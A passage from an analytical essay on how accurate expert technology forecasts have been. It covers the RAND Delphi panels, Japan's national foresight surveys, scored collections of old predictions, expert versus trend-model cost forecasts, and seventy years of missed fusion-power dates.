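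All five misses were late or have yet to happen, and nothing in the table arrived before its earlier quartile. The median was meant to be the date by which an invention had even odds of arriving, so if the panel had been well calibrated, about six of the twelve would have arrived by their median dates. Only two did, the light materials and the gene repair.

Gordon and Helmer also asked when respondents would be 90% confident, and this date was typically 1.8 times as far away as the date they gave even odds. By that rule, a panel that gave weather control an even chance by 1990 would have been 90% sure of it by about 2011. Five of the twelve technologies had not arrived by their 90% dates, compared with the one or so expected if the panels' confidence had been justified. The panels were therefore overconfident as well as too early, although twelve forecasts from a single study are a small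 sample.

Forecasts for the nearer future were more accurate. All four with a median date before 1975 came true roughly on time, compared with three of the eight later ones. Some of the early successes were easy to predict, however. Gordon and Helmer noticed that the space panel agreed closely about the next fifteen years and put this down to the firm timetable of projects already under way.

The later space forecasts did not come true. Together, the panels expected a permanent base on the Moon and crewed flights past Mars and Venus by 1984, and a crewed landing on Mars by 2000. All of this was physically possible. The space specialists had in effect forecast that governments would keep spending as they did in the early 1960s, but the last Apollo crew left the Moon in 1972.

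The weapons panel handled this difficulty better, because Gordon and Helmer asked it for one date if policy stayed the same and another if the government ordered a crash programme. For more than half the weapons, the panel thought a crash programme would at least halve the wait. When its members then had to give a single date, they had to guess what the government would do, and their answers varied more. A planner who can influence the budget would learn more from the two conditional dates than from the single one.

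Extrapolating the trend would have given a much closer forecast of the population in 2000 than the population panel did. The panel expected 5.1 billion people, and there were about 6.1 billion. Growth of 2% a year, roughly the rate of the early 1960s, would have given 6.4 billion. The panel's median forecast for 2100 was around 8 billion, a figure the world passed in 2022. Gordon and Helmer noted at the time that the panel's forecasts were well below a continuation of past growth.

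Seeking consensus can also easily lose ideas that only a few people take seriously, since a published list of forecasts leaves out whatever the organisers dropped on the way. The automation panel's second questionnaire included personal pocket-sized computers and a permanent telephone number for each individual, but neither is among the 25 developments in the panel's final results. Gordon and Helmer admitted abandoning some questions that seemed unimportant and on which opinions differed widely. In retrospect, they thought they should have pressed harder for the minority's reasons.

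### Whether asking again improves the answer

When Gordon and Helmer repeated a question, opinions converged, and the gap between the quartiles typically shrank to five eighths of its original size. But greater agreement does not necessarily make forecasts more accurate, and sometimes it grew because the question had changed. They first asked the automation panel when computers would become the most significant intelligence on Earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". They then asked instead when a machine would score above 150 on IQ tests. The panel soon agreed on a date around 1990, which was about thirty years too early.

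To test whether the rounds improve accuracy, Dalkey needed questions with known answers. In 1968 he gave students at the University of California, Los Angeles, about 350 factual questions of the kind found in an almanac. Fourteen groups of 11 to 30 students produced some 13,000 estimates. More often than not, anonymous feedback made a group's estimate more accurate, while face-to-face discussion made it less accurate.

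Dalkey also found that the average error on the first round rose in proportion to the spread of the answers, so wide disagreement was a warning sign. How far people changed their answers depended on their distance from the group's median and on their distance from the truth. The second effect could make the method work, because if students who roughly know a figure keep their answers while those who are guessing move towards the median, the next median will be more accurate.

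This is also why the result may not carry over to technologies that do not exist. Some of the students had probably seen the right number or something close to it, but no 1964 panelist could have known when the first fusion power station would be built. If no panelist has better information than the rest, they have little besides the first round's median to guide their second-round answers.

*Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), also from within RAND, attacked the method much more broadly. Sackman reviewed about 150 Delphi studies and judged the method against professional standards for questionnaires and experiments. He objected that organisers chose their "experts" by no repeatable method, and that laymen often gave indistinguishable answers. He also found the questions vague and said they invited snap judgments on complicated subjects. He thought the apparent consensus was group suggestion,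 because organisers showed people the majority's answer and then asked whether they would like to reconsider. He recommended that governments and companies stop using conventional Delphi until somebody had validated it.

Gordon and Helmer had anticipated several of these complaints. They conceded that perhaps most of their questions were ambiguous and that their respondents were not equally competent on everything they answered. They argued that the same faults affect every other way of using expert judgment, usually more severely, and that planners will use expert judgment anyway. Dalkey's experiments support them on committees. Sackman did not systematically compare Delphi with rival techniques, and he said that the unreliability of most Delphi results was suggested rather than proven.

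His point about suggestion is harder to answer. Gordon and Helmer themselves described the feedback as a mild, anonymous form of social pressure. The quartiles change in the same way whether respondents move towards the median because of a good argument or to avoid looking foolish. A narrower range is therefore weak evidence that the panel has learned anything, and it makes the experts look more certain than they were when they answered independently.

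Sackman also demanded that forecasts be compared with real outcomes. Kreling (1977), in *Should we trust the oracle?*, went back to the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast and asked them to review their predictions. Like the RAND panels, they had been too optimistic, and many had become thoroughly disillusioned with the exercise. Eight years is a short time to judge a long-range forecast, but developments that are already behind the forecast by then do not usually catch up.

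### Japan's national surveys

Japan has used the Delphi method on a far larger scale. Since 1971 it has surveyed its scientists and engineers about every five years on what science and technology will achieve over roughly the next thirty. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a government institute, now runs the surveys. Yokoo (2011), who worked there, reports in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* that specialists later reviewed the first five surveys and found that about 70% of the topics had come true in full or in part.

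Much of that figure comes from topics that were realized only in part. A chart in *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011), a study by the Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所) in Tokyo, shows these separately from fully realized topics, as they stood about twenty years after each survey. The numbers of topics and responses come from Yokoo.

| Survey | Topics | Responses | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
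|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 2,482 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 656 | 1,316 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 800 | 1,727 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 2,007 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 2,385 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The assessors did not compare the predicted years with the actual ones because, according to Yokoo, it is often difficult to tell when something was achieved. The 70% therefore measures whether the forecast outcomes happened, and is only weak evidence about timing. As a rough check on timing, the forecast dates were usually 15 to 20 years ahead, so if they were about right, at least half the topics should have come true after twenty years. The experts were far too optimistic in every survey if only full realisation counts, but they beat this standard every time if partial realisation counts too, so the result depends almost entirely on what "partly" means.

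Yokoo's assessors counted a topic as partly realized when only some of its contents had come about, or when it had come true from some points of view but not from others. 未来工学研究所's *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023), a later assessment of 1,596 topics from the surveys of the 1990s, also used the category for topics whose definition was unclear but which had come about to some extent. Its assessors first looked for press releases and news reports, then questioned NISTEP's network of experts about the doubtful cases, and left the final decision to people who had experience of the foresight surveys. The result was again about 70%. People with that experience know the subject, but they are not the most detached judges of whether a partly realized topic should count.

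Forecasts about health, medicine, life science, the environment and security had high success rates when partial successes counted, and those about information and communications technology did well when only full realisation counted. Transport and energy did badly. As in the RAND study, developments that the experts expected in the near future came true more often than distant ones.

Technical difficulty was the usual reason for failure. The 1992 respondents expected an HIV vaccine in 2003 and a treatment to prevent cancer from spreading in 2007, and neither came. According to Yokoo, each new survey gave a later date for the cancer treatment, and respondents to the ninth, in 2009 and 2010, expected doctors to be using it generally by 2032. Each forecast would have seemed reasonable on its own, and the repeated delays were visible only when the surveys were compared.

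In about 30% of the failed topics from the 1987 and 1992 surveys, another technology had made the original idea unnecessary. The 1992 respondents expected a worldwide ISDN network, a digital form of the telephone system, by 2004, but the internet did the same job better. Earlier panels had foreseen much of what people would use the internet for, though they were worse at predicting which technology would provide it. The 1971 survey, for example, expected a worldwide system for booking travel to arrive in 1980.

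The experts could also predict a technology too late. Shortly before February 1997, respondents to the sixth survey predicted that livestock would be cloned from ordinary body cells in 2015. That month a Scottish team announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned this way, who was already alive when the respondents answered. Yokoo blames the median, which can hide a far-sighted minority. It is just as likely that hardly any respondents knew about the work at one laboratory near Edinburgh, in which case no way of combining their answers would have helped.

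The second round has had modest effects in Japan. Yokoo and Koshiba's *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* found that repeating the questions in the tenth survey moved the predicted date two or three years later for about a fifth of the topics and narrowed the spread of answers for about half. As in 1964, the second round affected how closely the experts agreed more than the dates they predicted.

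The Japanese surveys are also meant to influence what they predict, since the government uses them to prepare its science and technology plans. A topic that attracts money because experts called it promising has a better chance of coming true. One of Gordon and Helmer's respondents thought this made such forecasts logically circular, and they replied with a short mathematical argument. Suppose a new battery has a 40% chance of success if the published forecast is zero, and every ten points on the forecast attract enough money to add five points to that chance. Publishing a probability *x* then makes the true chance 0.4 + 0.5*x*. An honest forecaster can still be correct by publishing 80%, because 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. But if assessors later find that the battery works, they cannot tell how much of the forecast's success was due to foresight rather than funding.

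The surveys have continued to grow. The eleventh, in 2019, asked experts about 702 topics and received 6,697 responses in the first round and 5,352 in the second. The twelfth ran in two rounds between June and September 2024. NISTEP's call for participants, *【アンケート】第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い* (2024), announced about 836 topics in eight fields and a horizon of 2055. NISTEP added the results to its database in 2025, according to 岸本 and 富澤's *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移* (2025). If the assessors wait about twenty years, as usual, they will evaluate these forecasts in the mid-2040s.

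## Collections of past technology forecasts scored in hindsight

The RAND and Japanese panels answered questionnaires, but most predictions about technology appear in books, magazines and official reports. Several researchers have gone through old publications of this kind and counted how many of the predictions came true. Most of these predictions came from individual authors, so they are better evidence of what experts know than of what pooling their opinions adds. The success rate ranges from 7% in one count to 89% in another, depending on who counted and how.

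### Four collections

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared what Americans had predicted in those fifty years with what happened.

Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, examined a hundred innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely by 2000 in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*. According to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016), eight judges from industry and universities rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"). Cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business got some of the best ratings, while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives got some of the worst.

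The largest collection began as a study by the Tauri Group, a consultancy, for the US Defense Department. According to the trade site New Space Economy, analysts working on the 2012 version extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 specific enough to assess, and managed to verify 1,055. Fye and colleagues (2013) published results from this work in the journal article *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*.

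*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) covers 81 forecasts about land warfare in 2020. The forecasts came from five sets of writings, mostly from the 1990s, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists assessed them. They could skip forecasts outside their field, but every forecast received at least four assessments. Kott and Perconti also give the success rates that Fye and colleagues found.

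| Forecasts | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| American predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled, or in the process of fulfilment | Under half |
| Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations | Average rating of 2 ("Okay") or better | About 45% |
| Tauri Group collection, up to 10 years ahead | Happened near the forecast date, give or take 30% of the horizon | 38–39% |
| Tauri Group collection, 11 years ahead or more | Same rule | 14% |
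| Military technologies for 2020 | Fully tested, on sale or in use by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

### How 76% and "under half" can both be true

One of the military forecasts, from the 1991 novel and a later army project, was that "a combat air platform will use tilt-rotor", meaning rotors that swivel so that an aircraft can take off like a helicopter and cruise like an aeroplane. The US Marine Corps sent a tilt-rotor aircraft, the V-22 Osprey, to Iraq in 2007. Kott and Perconti counted a technology if any developed country had it in operation by 2020, so the Osprey seems to qualify. But six of the seven assessors gave the forecast half marks and the seventh gave it none, perhaps because the Osprey mainly carries troops.

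Fye and colleagues' rule gives a different result because it requires the event to happen close to the forecast date. For the 29 years between 1991 and 2020, the allowed error is 30%, or 8.7 years, so the Osprey would have had to arrive between 2011 and 2028. It came about four years too early. The novelist gets partial credit for predicting what would exist by 2020 but no credit for the timing.

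Technologies that arrive late cause the same problem. If one of Kahn and Wiener's innovations appeared in 2008, it missed their deadline, but the 30% rule would count it as correct because their 33-year horizon gives a window from 1990 to 2010. Wise was more lenient still and gave credit for predictions that were only on their way to coming true, which makes his "under half" a rather poor result. Fye and colleagues also excluded forecasts with horizons of more than 20 years, so their 14% does not directly contradict Kott and Perconti's 76%.

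The success rate also depends on how partial credit is treated. Seven of the 81 military forecasts received exactly half marks, and the rate is 81% if they count as right and 73% if they count as wrong. Kott and Perconti give a third figure of 89%, which includes every forecast that pointed to a field where research has advanced and is still funded. That standard would also count the RAND panel's forecast of fusion power by 1986 as a success.

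Disagreement among judges also affected the two studies' results differently. If seven of Albright's eight judges rated a forecast "Okay" and the eighth rated it "Not yet", the average was 2.125 and the forecast failed. To pass, it needed a "Bingo" from one of the other judges, a rating meant for truly remarkable predictions, so a single vote could make a correct but unsurprising forecast fail. Kott and Perconti adopted the prevailing view when their assessors disagreed and gave extra weight to those who knew the field best, so a lone doubter usually made no difference.

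A sympathetic judge can raise a score much further than that. The inventor Ray Kurzweil claims that 86% of his predictions have come true. In *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, the software engineer Dan Luu checked the Wikipedia list that one of Kurzweil's admirers had cited for this figure, and found that 7% of the predictions had come true. The admirer counted 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because they were a year or two off. Without those 12, the figure would still be 78%, so nearly all the gap comes from how generously each judge read the predictions.

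The choice of forecasts matters as much as the scoring. Kott and Perconti left out predictions that were too vague to judge and removed the caveats from the rest. They treated a statement that something might be available if research went well as a prediction that it would be available by 2020, and gave it full credit if it was and none if it was not. Some of the remaining forecasts were easy. One was that drones would be used as scouts, which Israel had already done in 1982. Others contradicted each other. Two sources expected aircraft to carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft, while a third expected no laser weapons on aircraft. The average score for the whole list would not have helped a planner in 2000 decide whether to buy lasers.

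A stricter test is whether a technology became a big business. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, looked up the sales of 40 "breakthrough technologies" that the editors of MIT's *Technology Review* had chosen between 2001 and 2005 after consulting experts. He set seven aside as too vague. Of the other 33, four, or 12%, had sales of more than $10 billion, mostly in 2015. The success rate would be 36% with a threshold of $1 billion and 58% with a threshold of $100 million. The results also depend on when sales are checked. Natural language processing counted as a failure because its sales were less than $5 billion, but the field has since produced chatbots with more than a billion users.

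Funk also found eight technologies with sales above $10 billion that the magazine had never listed, including smartphones and cloud computing. Kott and Perconti consider such omissions just as serious as false predictions, since an army may face an enemy with a weapon it did not expect, but they did not try to count them. If omissions are not counted, a forecaster who names only technologies that are likely to succeed can get a high score while missing the ones that matter most.

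### Which forecasts did better

Forecasts about computing did well in all three collections where fields were compared. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with half or fewer in each of the other eight fields. In Kott and Perconti's collection, forecasts about sensors, networks and other information technology averaged 87%, and those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 65%. The difference was statistically significant whether half marks counted as right (*p* = 0.004) or wrong (*p* = 0.035). Nearly half of the 81 forecasts were about information technology, which partly explains the high overall score.

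Albright attributes the good record to trends that forecasters could follow, since computers and communication equipment were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967. If he is right, the record may not extend to computer capabilities that lack such a trend. For example, the RAND panel's forecast of a machine that could score above 150 on IQ tests was about thirty years too early.

Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of a forecast, such as its subject and where it was published, and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts with shorter horizons were more accurate, even though the 30% rule allows a twenty-year forecast an error of six years and a five-year forecast only a year and a half. Quantitative methods, such as continuing a measured trend, were the most accurate, but expert opinion produced the most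 forecasts of events that eventually happened. Fye and colleagues conclude that expert opinion is best for predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

That fits the difference between outcome and timing forecasts well, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because nobody assigned the methods to the questions at random. A forecaster can continue a trend only where someone has measured it, and the timing of those developments may be easier to forecast by any method. Experts get the questions without such data, including most questions about technologies that do not yet exist.

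The RAND panels' wrong dates were always too early, whereas the forecasts in this collection were as likely to be too late as too early. However, comparing forecast dates with actual dates can easily leave out the most premature forecasts, because an event that still has not happened has no actual date.

Wise found that accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the particular subject. Forecasts that things would stay the same were no more accurate than forecasts of change, and predictions of a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. These were published predictions, though, so the non-experts may have done about as well as the experts partly by repeating the experts' views. A journalist who writes about the future of aviation, for example, has probably talked to engineers.

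Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the forecasts on their list. Muehlhauser considers a more charitable reading, that they only thought most of the innovations had a good chance, but a second list in the book counts against it. That list contains 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet at even money, "give or take a factor of five". The top of that range, odds of five to one, is a probability of 83%, so they must have thought the innovations on the main list were likelier than that. If they gave each a 90% chance and 45% came true, their Brier score was 0.45, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering "50%" every time. They said that the book was not an attempt to predict the future, but a list of very likely innovations still seems to be a set of predictions.

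### Experts against trend models on energy costs

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) made a fairer comparison in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* by testing experts and trend models on the same technologies. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists these as nuclear electricity, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cell, which make hydrogen from water. The experts had estimated future costs in structured surveys. Meng and colleagues used four models to generate forecasts starting from various past years, then checked both sets of forecasts against actual 2019 costs.

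The models continue a trend in one of two ways. Wright's law relates cost to experience: every time the total number of units ever produced doubles, the cost of a unit falls by the same percentage. If *x* is the total produced so far and *C*₀ was the cost when that total was *x*₀, the cost now is

*C* = *C*₀(*x*/*x*₀)⁻ᵇ

where a larger *b* means faster learning. With a fall of 20% per doubling, a solar panel that costs $100 today will cost $80 after one doubling and about $51 after three. Moore's law, in its general form, makes cost fall by a fixed percentage every year instead. The two give the same forecast as long as total production grows at a steady rate, because the doublings then come at equal intervals. They part when growth speeds up or slows down. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such laws on past data for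 62 technologies, and Wright's law gave the best forecasts.

The forecasts of 2019 costs came with a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should contain the real cost nine times out of ten. Some of the experts' ranges contained it, but the models' ranges did so much more often. The models' medians were also closer to the real cost for five of the six technologies. Both experts and models overestimated costs for five of the six.

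Experts surveyed in 2015 underestimated how far wind power costs would fall. According to a technical brief from Berkeley Lab, costs in 2019 and 2020 were below even the low figures to which the experts had given a 10% chance. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports a new survey from 2020, in which the cost forecasts were about 50% lower than those made in 2015. Trend models would also have had trouble, because onshore wind costs were falling with experience two to four times as fast as in the past.

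These experts were too pessimistic about the cost of solar and wind power, while the RAND panels were too optimistic about fusion, weather control and much else. The two results are compatible because experts can easily underestimate how fast factories will cut the cost of an existing product and overestimate how soon a laboratory will produce a new one. Solar panels and wind turbines were already on sale, and governments were paying people to install them, so manufacturers had many chances to learn how to make them more cheaply. The RAND panels were mostly forecasting dates for technologies that nobody had yet made.

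Meng and colleagues do not claim that models beat experts in general. In CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, they note that they could compare only six technologies, over ten years at most, and that their costs are correlated. The same climate policies helped make several of the technologies cheaper, so the six cases provide fewer than six independent tests.

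The models also need a history of costs, which an unbuilt technology does not have. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 method in which experts rate two things they can judge today, how complex a design is and how much it must vary between customers. Researchers then look up how fast costs have fallen for existing technologies with similar ratings. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped 83–100% with actual costs. That is encouraging, although the costs of all three were already known when the researchers chose the method.

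### Whether old forecasts can teach us anything

In 2019 Muehlhauser, who worked for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, looked for evidence on forecasts of ten years or more. He knew the work of Albright, of Fye and colleagues, and of Kott and Perconti, and he commissioned a follow-up to the Tauri Group study. He concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that it is hard to learn much of value from any of this work.

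Many of the forecasts are too imprecise to score. One from 1964 was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. If wide access means thousands of people, the early internet fulfilled the forecast, but if it means billions, it came at least a decade too early. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. A 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants by 2000, but the follow-up study found no count for exactly that year and had to estimate one.

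Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration, and there is rarely a baseline to show how hard the questions were. The Tauri Group compared its forecasts with random guesses, and six of the eight forecasting methods did better, but Muehlhauser does not find the comparison convincing. It is unclear what a random guess about the date of an invention would be. Kott and Perconti cite 18 yes-or-no predictions about mental health care, made in 1981 for 2011, of which 13 (72%) were right. That is close to their own figure, but someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about one time in twenty.

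Muehlhauser has three further objections. Forecasters had little reason to try hard, since hardly anyone planned to check their forecasts. The studies were not experiments, so they cannot show why some forecasts did better than others. Today's forecasters may also differ from past ones, because they can learn from these failures and practise giving calibrated probabilities.

The objections about wording and yardsticks weaken the headline figures most, so neither 76% nor 45% should be read as the chance that the next expert forecast will come true. The objections matter less for comparisons within a collection, where the same judges applied the same rule to every forecast. Harsh judging would have lowered the scores for both computers and weapons, so it cannot easily explain why computers did better. The scoring also cannot easily explain why forecasts with short horizons did better.

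The main argument for using these records is that nothing better exists. Muehlhauser would ideally have a series of experiments in which people make many long-range forecasts by different methods, but each would take at least ten years to produce a result. Someone deciding this year whether to fund a technology will use some idea of how reliable experts are, and without these collections that idea would probably come from a few famous stories like Rutherford's. Kott and Perconti go further and conclude that long-term forecasts "can be quite accurate", but their data cannot support that as a general claim because nobody knows how well a simple rule would have done on the same 81 forecasts.

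A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *How feasible is long range forecasting* thought the question was too general because long-range forecasting is trivially possible in some cases and impossible in others. For example, forecasts of the world's population in twenty years are usually close, but nobody can name the winner of an election that far ahead. Before relying on the success rate of an old collection of forecasts, a planner should therefore check whether they resemble the one at hand in subject, time horizon and how much of the technology already existed.

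## Fusion power and quantum computers: agreement that it will work, doubt about when

Specialists have repeatedly forecast when fusion power and large quantum computers will arrive, and nearly all have expected both to work eventually. Their successive forecasts show how far a date can move while confidence in the outcome hardly changes. Most collections of old predictions can't show this because they contain only one forecast for each technology.

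### Seventy years of dates for fusion

A fusion power station would join the nuclei of light elements, usually deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and use the heat to make electricity. Hydrogen bombs showed in the 1950s that the reaction releases enormous energy. To control it, most researchers have tried to hold a very hot gas, called a plasma, inside magnetic fields, usually in a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak.

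In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. The RAND panel of 1964 expected controlled fusion power by 1986. *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000), a Congressional Research Service report, traces the long series of dates that American officials gave Congress.

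| Year | Forecaster | Event | Date given | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Homi Bhabha | A way to control fusion | 1975 | 20 years |
| 1967 | Atomic Energy Commission | Proof of scientific feasibility | 1977–78 | 10–11 years |
| 1971 | Atomic Energy Commission | The same, with adequate funding | 1980 | 9 years |
| 1974 | Atomic Energy Commission | Demonstration power station | Late 1990s | About 24 years |
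| 1976 | Energy Research and Development Administration | The same, at the government's slower pace | 2005–2010 | 29–34 years |
| 1980 | Congress, as a target in law | Demonstration power station | 2000 | 20 years |
| 1984 | Department of Energy | Practical fusion power | 2024–2034 | 40–50 years |
| 1990 | Advisers to the Department of Energy | Commercial fusion | 2025 | 35 years |

Every date in the table that has passed was missed. In Physics Today's *Fusion power's future*, a physicist with sixty years in the field recalls that the promised wait used to equal the age of the research programme: ten years when it was ten years old, twenty when it was twenty. He adds that people told the same joke about electric rocket propulsion, which hundreds of spacecraft now use. Repeated missed dates are a good reason to distrust the next date, but a much weaker reason to think the technology will never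 arrive.

The predicted wait has also stopped growing. Takeda (2023) reviewed published forecasts and found that they were most pessimistic in 2006, when they put a demonstration plant 29.2 years away on average. Thirty years before the review, scientists had put fusion 19.3 years away. That figure rose to 28.3 years a decade later, then fell to 27.8 a decade after that and 17.8 at the time of the review. Adding each wait to the year of the forecast gives arrival dates of about 2012, 2031, 2041 and 2041. The expected date slipped by nineteen years in the first decade, by ten in the second and not at all in the third.

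Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026), in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, plotted forecasts from 1986 to 2025 and concluded instead that a conventional magnetic reactor will not be available in the foreseeable future. But they fitted straight lines to the whole period, which would hide any recent change of direction.

### Energy gain and a working power station

The events in the table range from a laboratory result to a commercial product. Physicists measure laboratory success by the scientific gain, Q, which is the fusion energy released divided by the energy that goes into heating the fuel. At break-even, Q is 1.

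On 5 December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules (MJ) of laser light at a target containing deuterium and tritium. The fuel released 3.15 MJ, about 1.5 times the laser energy, making this the first laboratory fusion experiment to pass break-even. According to Long Now's *A fusion breakthrough, a lesson on the pace of progress*, the inventor Danny Hillis predicted in 2010 that an experiment would pass break-even by the end of 2020. His date was two years too early, but much closer than the Atomic Energy Commission's 1971 prediction.

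The lasers drew about 300 MJ from the grid for that shot. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) criticized a Department of Energy video about the achievement for leaving out this energy. The blog post *The Star that Never Rises*, by needsofthemany98, describes a stricter measure, wall-plug gain, which is the fusion energy divided by all the electricity the facility uses. For the 2022 shot it was 3.15/300, or about 0.01.

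A power station that turns 40% of its heat into electricity needs a wall-plug gain of 1/0.4 = 2.5 to supply itself, and more to have any electricity left to sell. At that efficiency, the 2022 shot would have produced about 1.3 MJ of electricity from the 300 MJ it used. More efficient lasers would close part of the gap, but a laser power station would also have to fire at least once a second, all day, while the National Ignition Facility fires about once a day.

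Magnetic fusion has not reached scientific break-even. Rafelski and Steinmetz give its record as a Q of 0.63, which the Joint European Torus in England set in 1997.

### The 1976 plan and its five dates

In July 1976 the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which then ran the American fusion programme, published a more careful forecast. *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* lays out five funding plans, called Logics, each with its own date for a demonstration power station.

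| Plan | Funding | Demonstration plant | Cost from 1978 (1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Research at an arbitrary level | Might never be built | No total |
| Logic II | Moderate growth, new projects wait for money | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III | Ample, within reason | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV | Money a secondary concern | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| Logic V | All reasonable requests granted at once | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

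Logic IV would have cost less than Logic II because it would have finished earlier, with fewer years of running costs. Only Logic V, with its many parallel machines, was much more expensive.

The dates also depended on how the physics turned out. For Logic III, ERDA expected a tokamak plant in 1998, or in 1995 if results by 1979 were good and 2005 if they were disappointing. If the results were poor, the programme would reassess its approach, and ERDA gave no date.

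From 1978 to 1980, the government spent roughly $940 million on magnetic fusion by Rowberg's figures, close to the $920 million that Logic II required (all amounts are in 1978 dollars). Congress then wrote the more ambitious target of 2000 into the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980, but it did not provide the money. According to *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, President Carter signed the Act just as the energy crisis was ending, and the government never carried it out. By 1990 spending was about $170 million, while Logic II called for $613 million. From 1978 to 1998, the programme received about $4.5 billion, or 29% of the cost of Logic III.

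### Whether money explains the delay

Supporters of fusion often cite the 1976 plan in their defence. A reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* argues that planners promised fusion in 15 to 30 years if they got the money, but also described a level of funding at which it would never come. The physicist Steven Cowley joked in the *New Yorker* that America had spent close to the maximum possible "in order to never get there" (quoted in Steger 2021).

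The defence is correct as far as scoring goes. ERDA's date of 1998 was a conditional forecast, and if the condition is not met, the forecast is neither right nor wrong. To turn conditional forecasts into an ordinary one, a planner has to weight each by the probability of its condition:

P(plant by 1998) = the sum, over funding levels, of P(funding level) × P(plant by 1998 at that level)

Suppose ERDA's engineers had estimated a 60% chance of a plant by 1998 with Logic III funding and a 2% chance without it, and someone who knew Congress well had estimated a 20% chance of that funding. The overall chance of a plant by 1998 would then be 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.02, or about 14%. An electricity company needed this overall figure because it had no say in the budget.

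There are reasons to doubt that ERDA would have met its date even with full funding. The plan included the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton, which Congress did fund. ERDA expected it to start in mid-1981, and Congress expected it to give the first major demonstration of break-even. It started in December 1982, did not burn a full deuterium–tritium mixture until 1993, and reached a Q of only about 0.3. The forecast was too optimistic even for a funded machine, though budget cuts elsewhere in the programme may have slowed the experiments.

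American spending was also only part of the world total. ERDA estimated in 1976 that the United States accounted for about a third of the world's effort, and Rowberg notes that by 2000 the European and Japanese programmes were considerably larger than the American one. They had not built a demonstration plant either.

Some of the remaining problems are hard for reasons other than money. *The Future of Nuclear Energy* (2009) attacks the belief, which it says physicists learn at university, that enough public funding would remove every major obstacle. One such obstacle is the supply of tritium, which has a half-life of about twelve years and so is practically absent from nature. Rafelski and Steinmetz calculate that a one-gigawatt plant would burn about 160 kilograms a year, whereas licensed laboratories typically store 10 to 100 grams. A plant would have to make its own by surrounding the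 reaction with lithium, which turns into tritium and helium when it absorbs neutrons, and would have to collect the heat at the same time. They think doing both may be harder than scaling up the fusion reaction. They favour other kinds of fusion, and Rafelski is an inventor on several patents for them, but the need for tritium is not in dispute.

A shortage of money probably explains why nobody had a demonstration plant by 2005, and more money would very likely have brought one closer. But the shortage does not show that the date of 1998 was sound.

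### ITER and the fusion companies

ITER, an international tokamak under construction in southern France, has received far more money than any earlier fusion experiment. Its designers intend it to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a Q of 10, but it will not generate electricity. When the partners signed their agreement in 2006, they expected the first plasma in 2016. The schedule announced in 2024 has research operation beginning in 2034 and operation with deuterium and tritium in 2039. The start was therefore still ten years away in 2024, as it had been in 2006, though the machine that starts in 2034 should be more complete than the one planned for 2016.

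Rafelski and Steinmetz call ITER a journey without end and believe that dilute magnetic plasmas have no future in civilian power. They still expect fusion to work, and they would be surprised if a fusion reactor unrelated to ITER were not running before 2039, which is earlier than many supporters of fusion predict.

Private fusion companies are also optimistic. Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) reports that their trade body, the Fusion Industry Association, surveyed 56 of them in 2026, and 71% expected the first plant to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s. In the association's first survey, in 2021, just over two-thirds of 35 companies expected fusion electricity on the grid in the 2030s. The expected decade has not changed in five years, which is better than the old habit of moving the date back each year. However, these answers would not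 show a delay within the decade, such as from 2031 to 2038.

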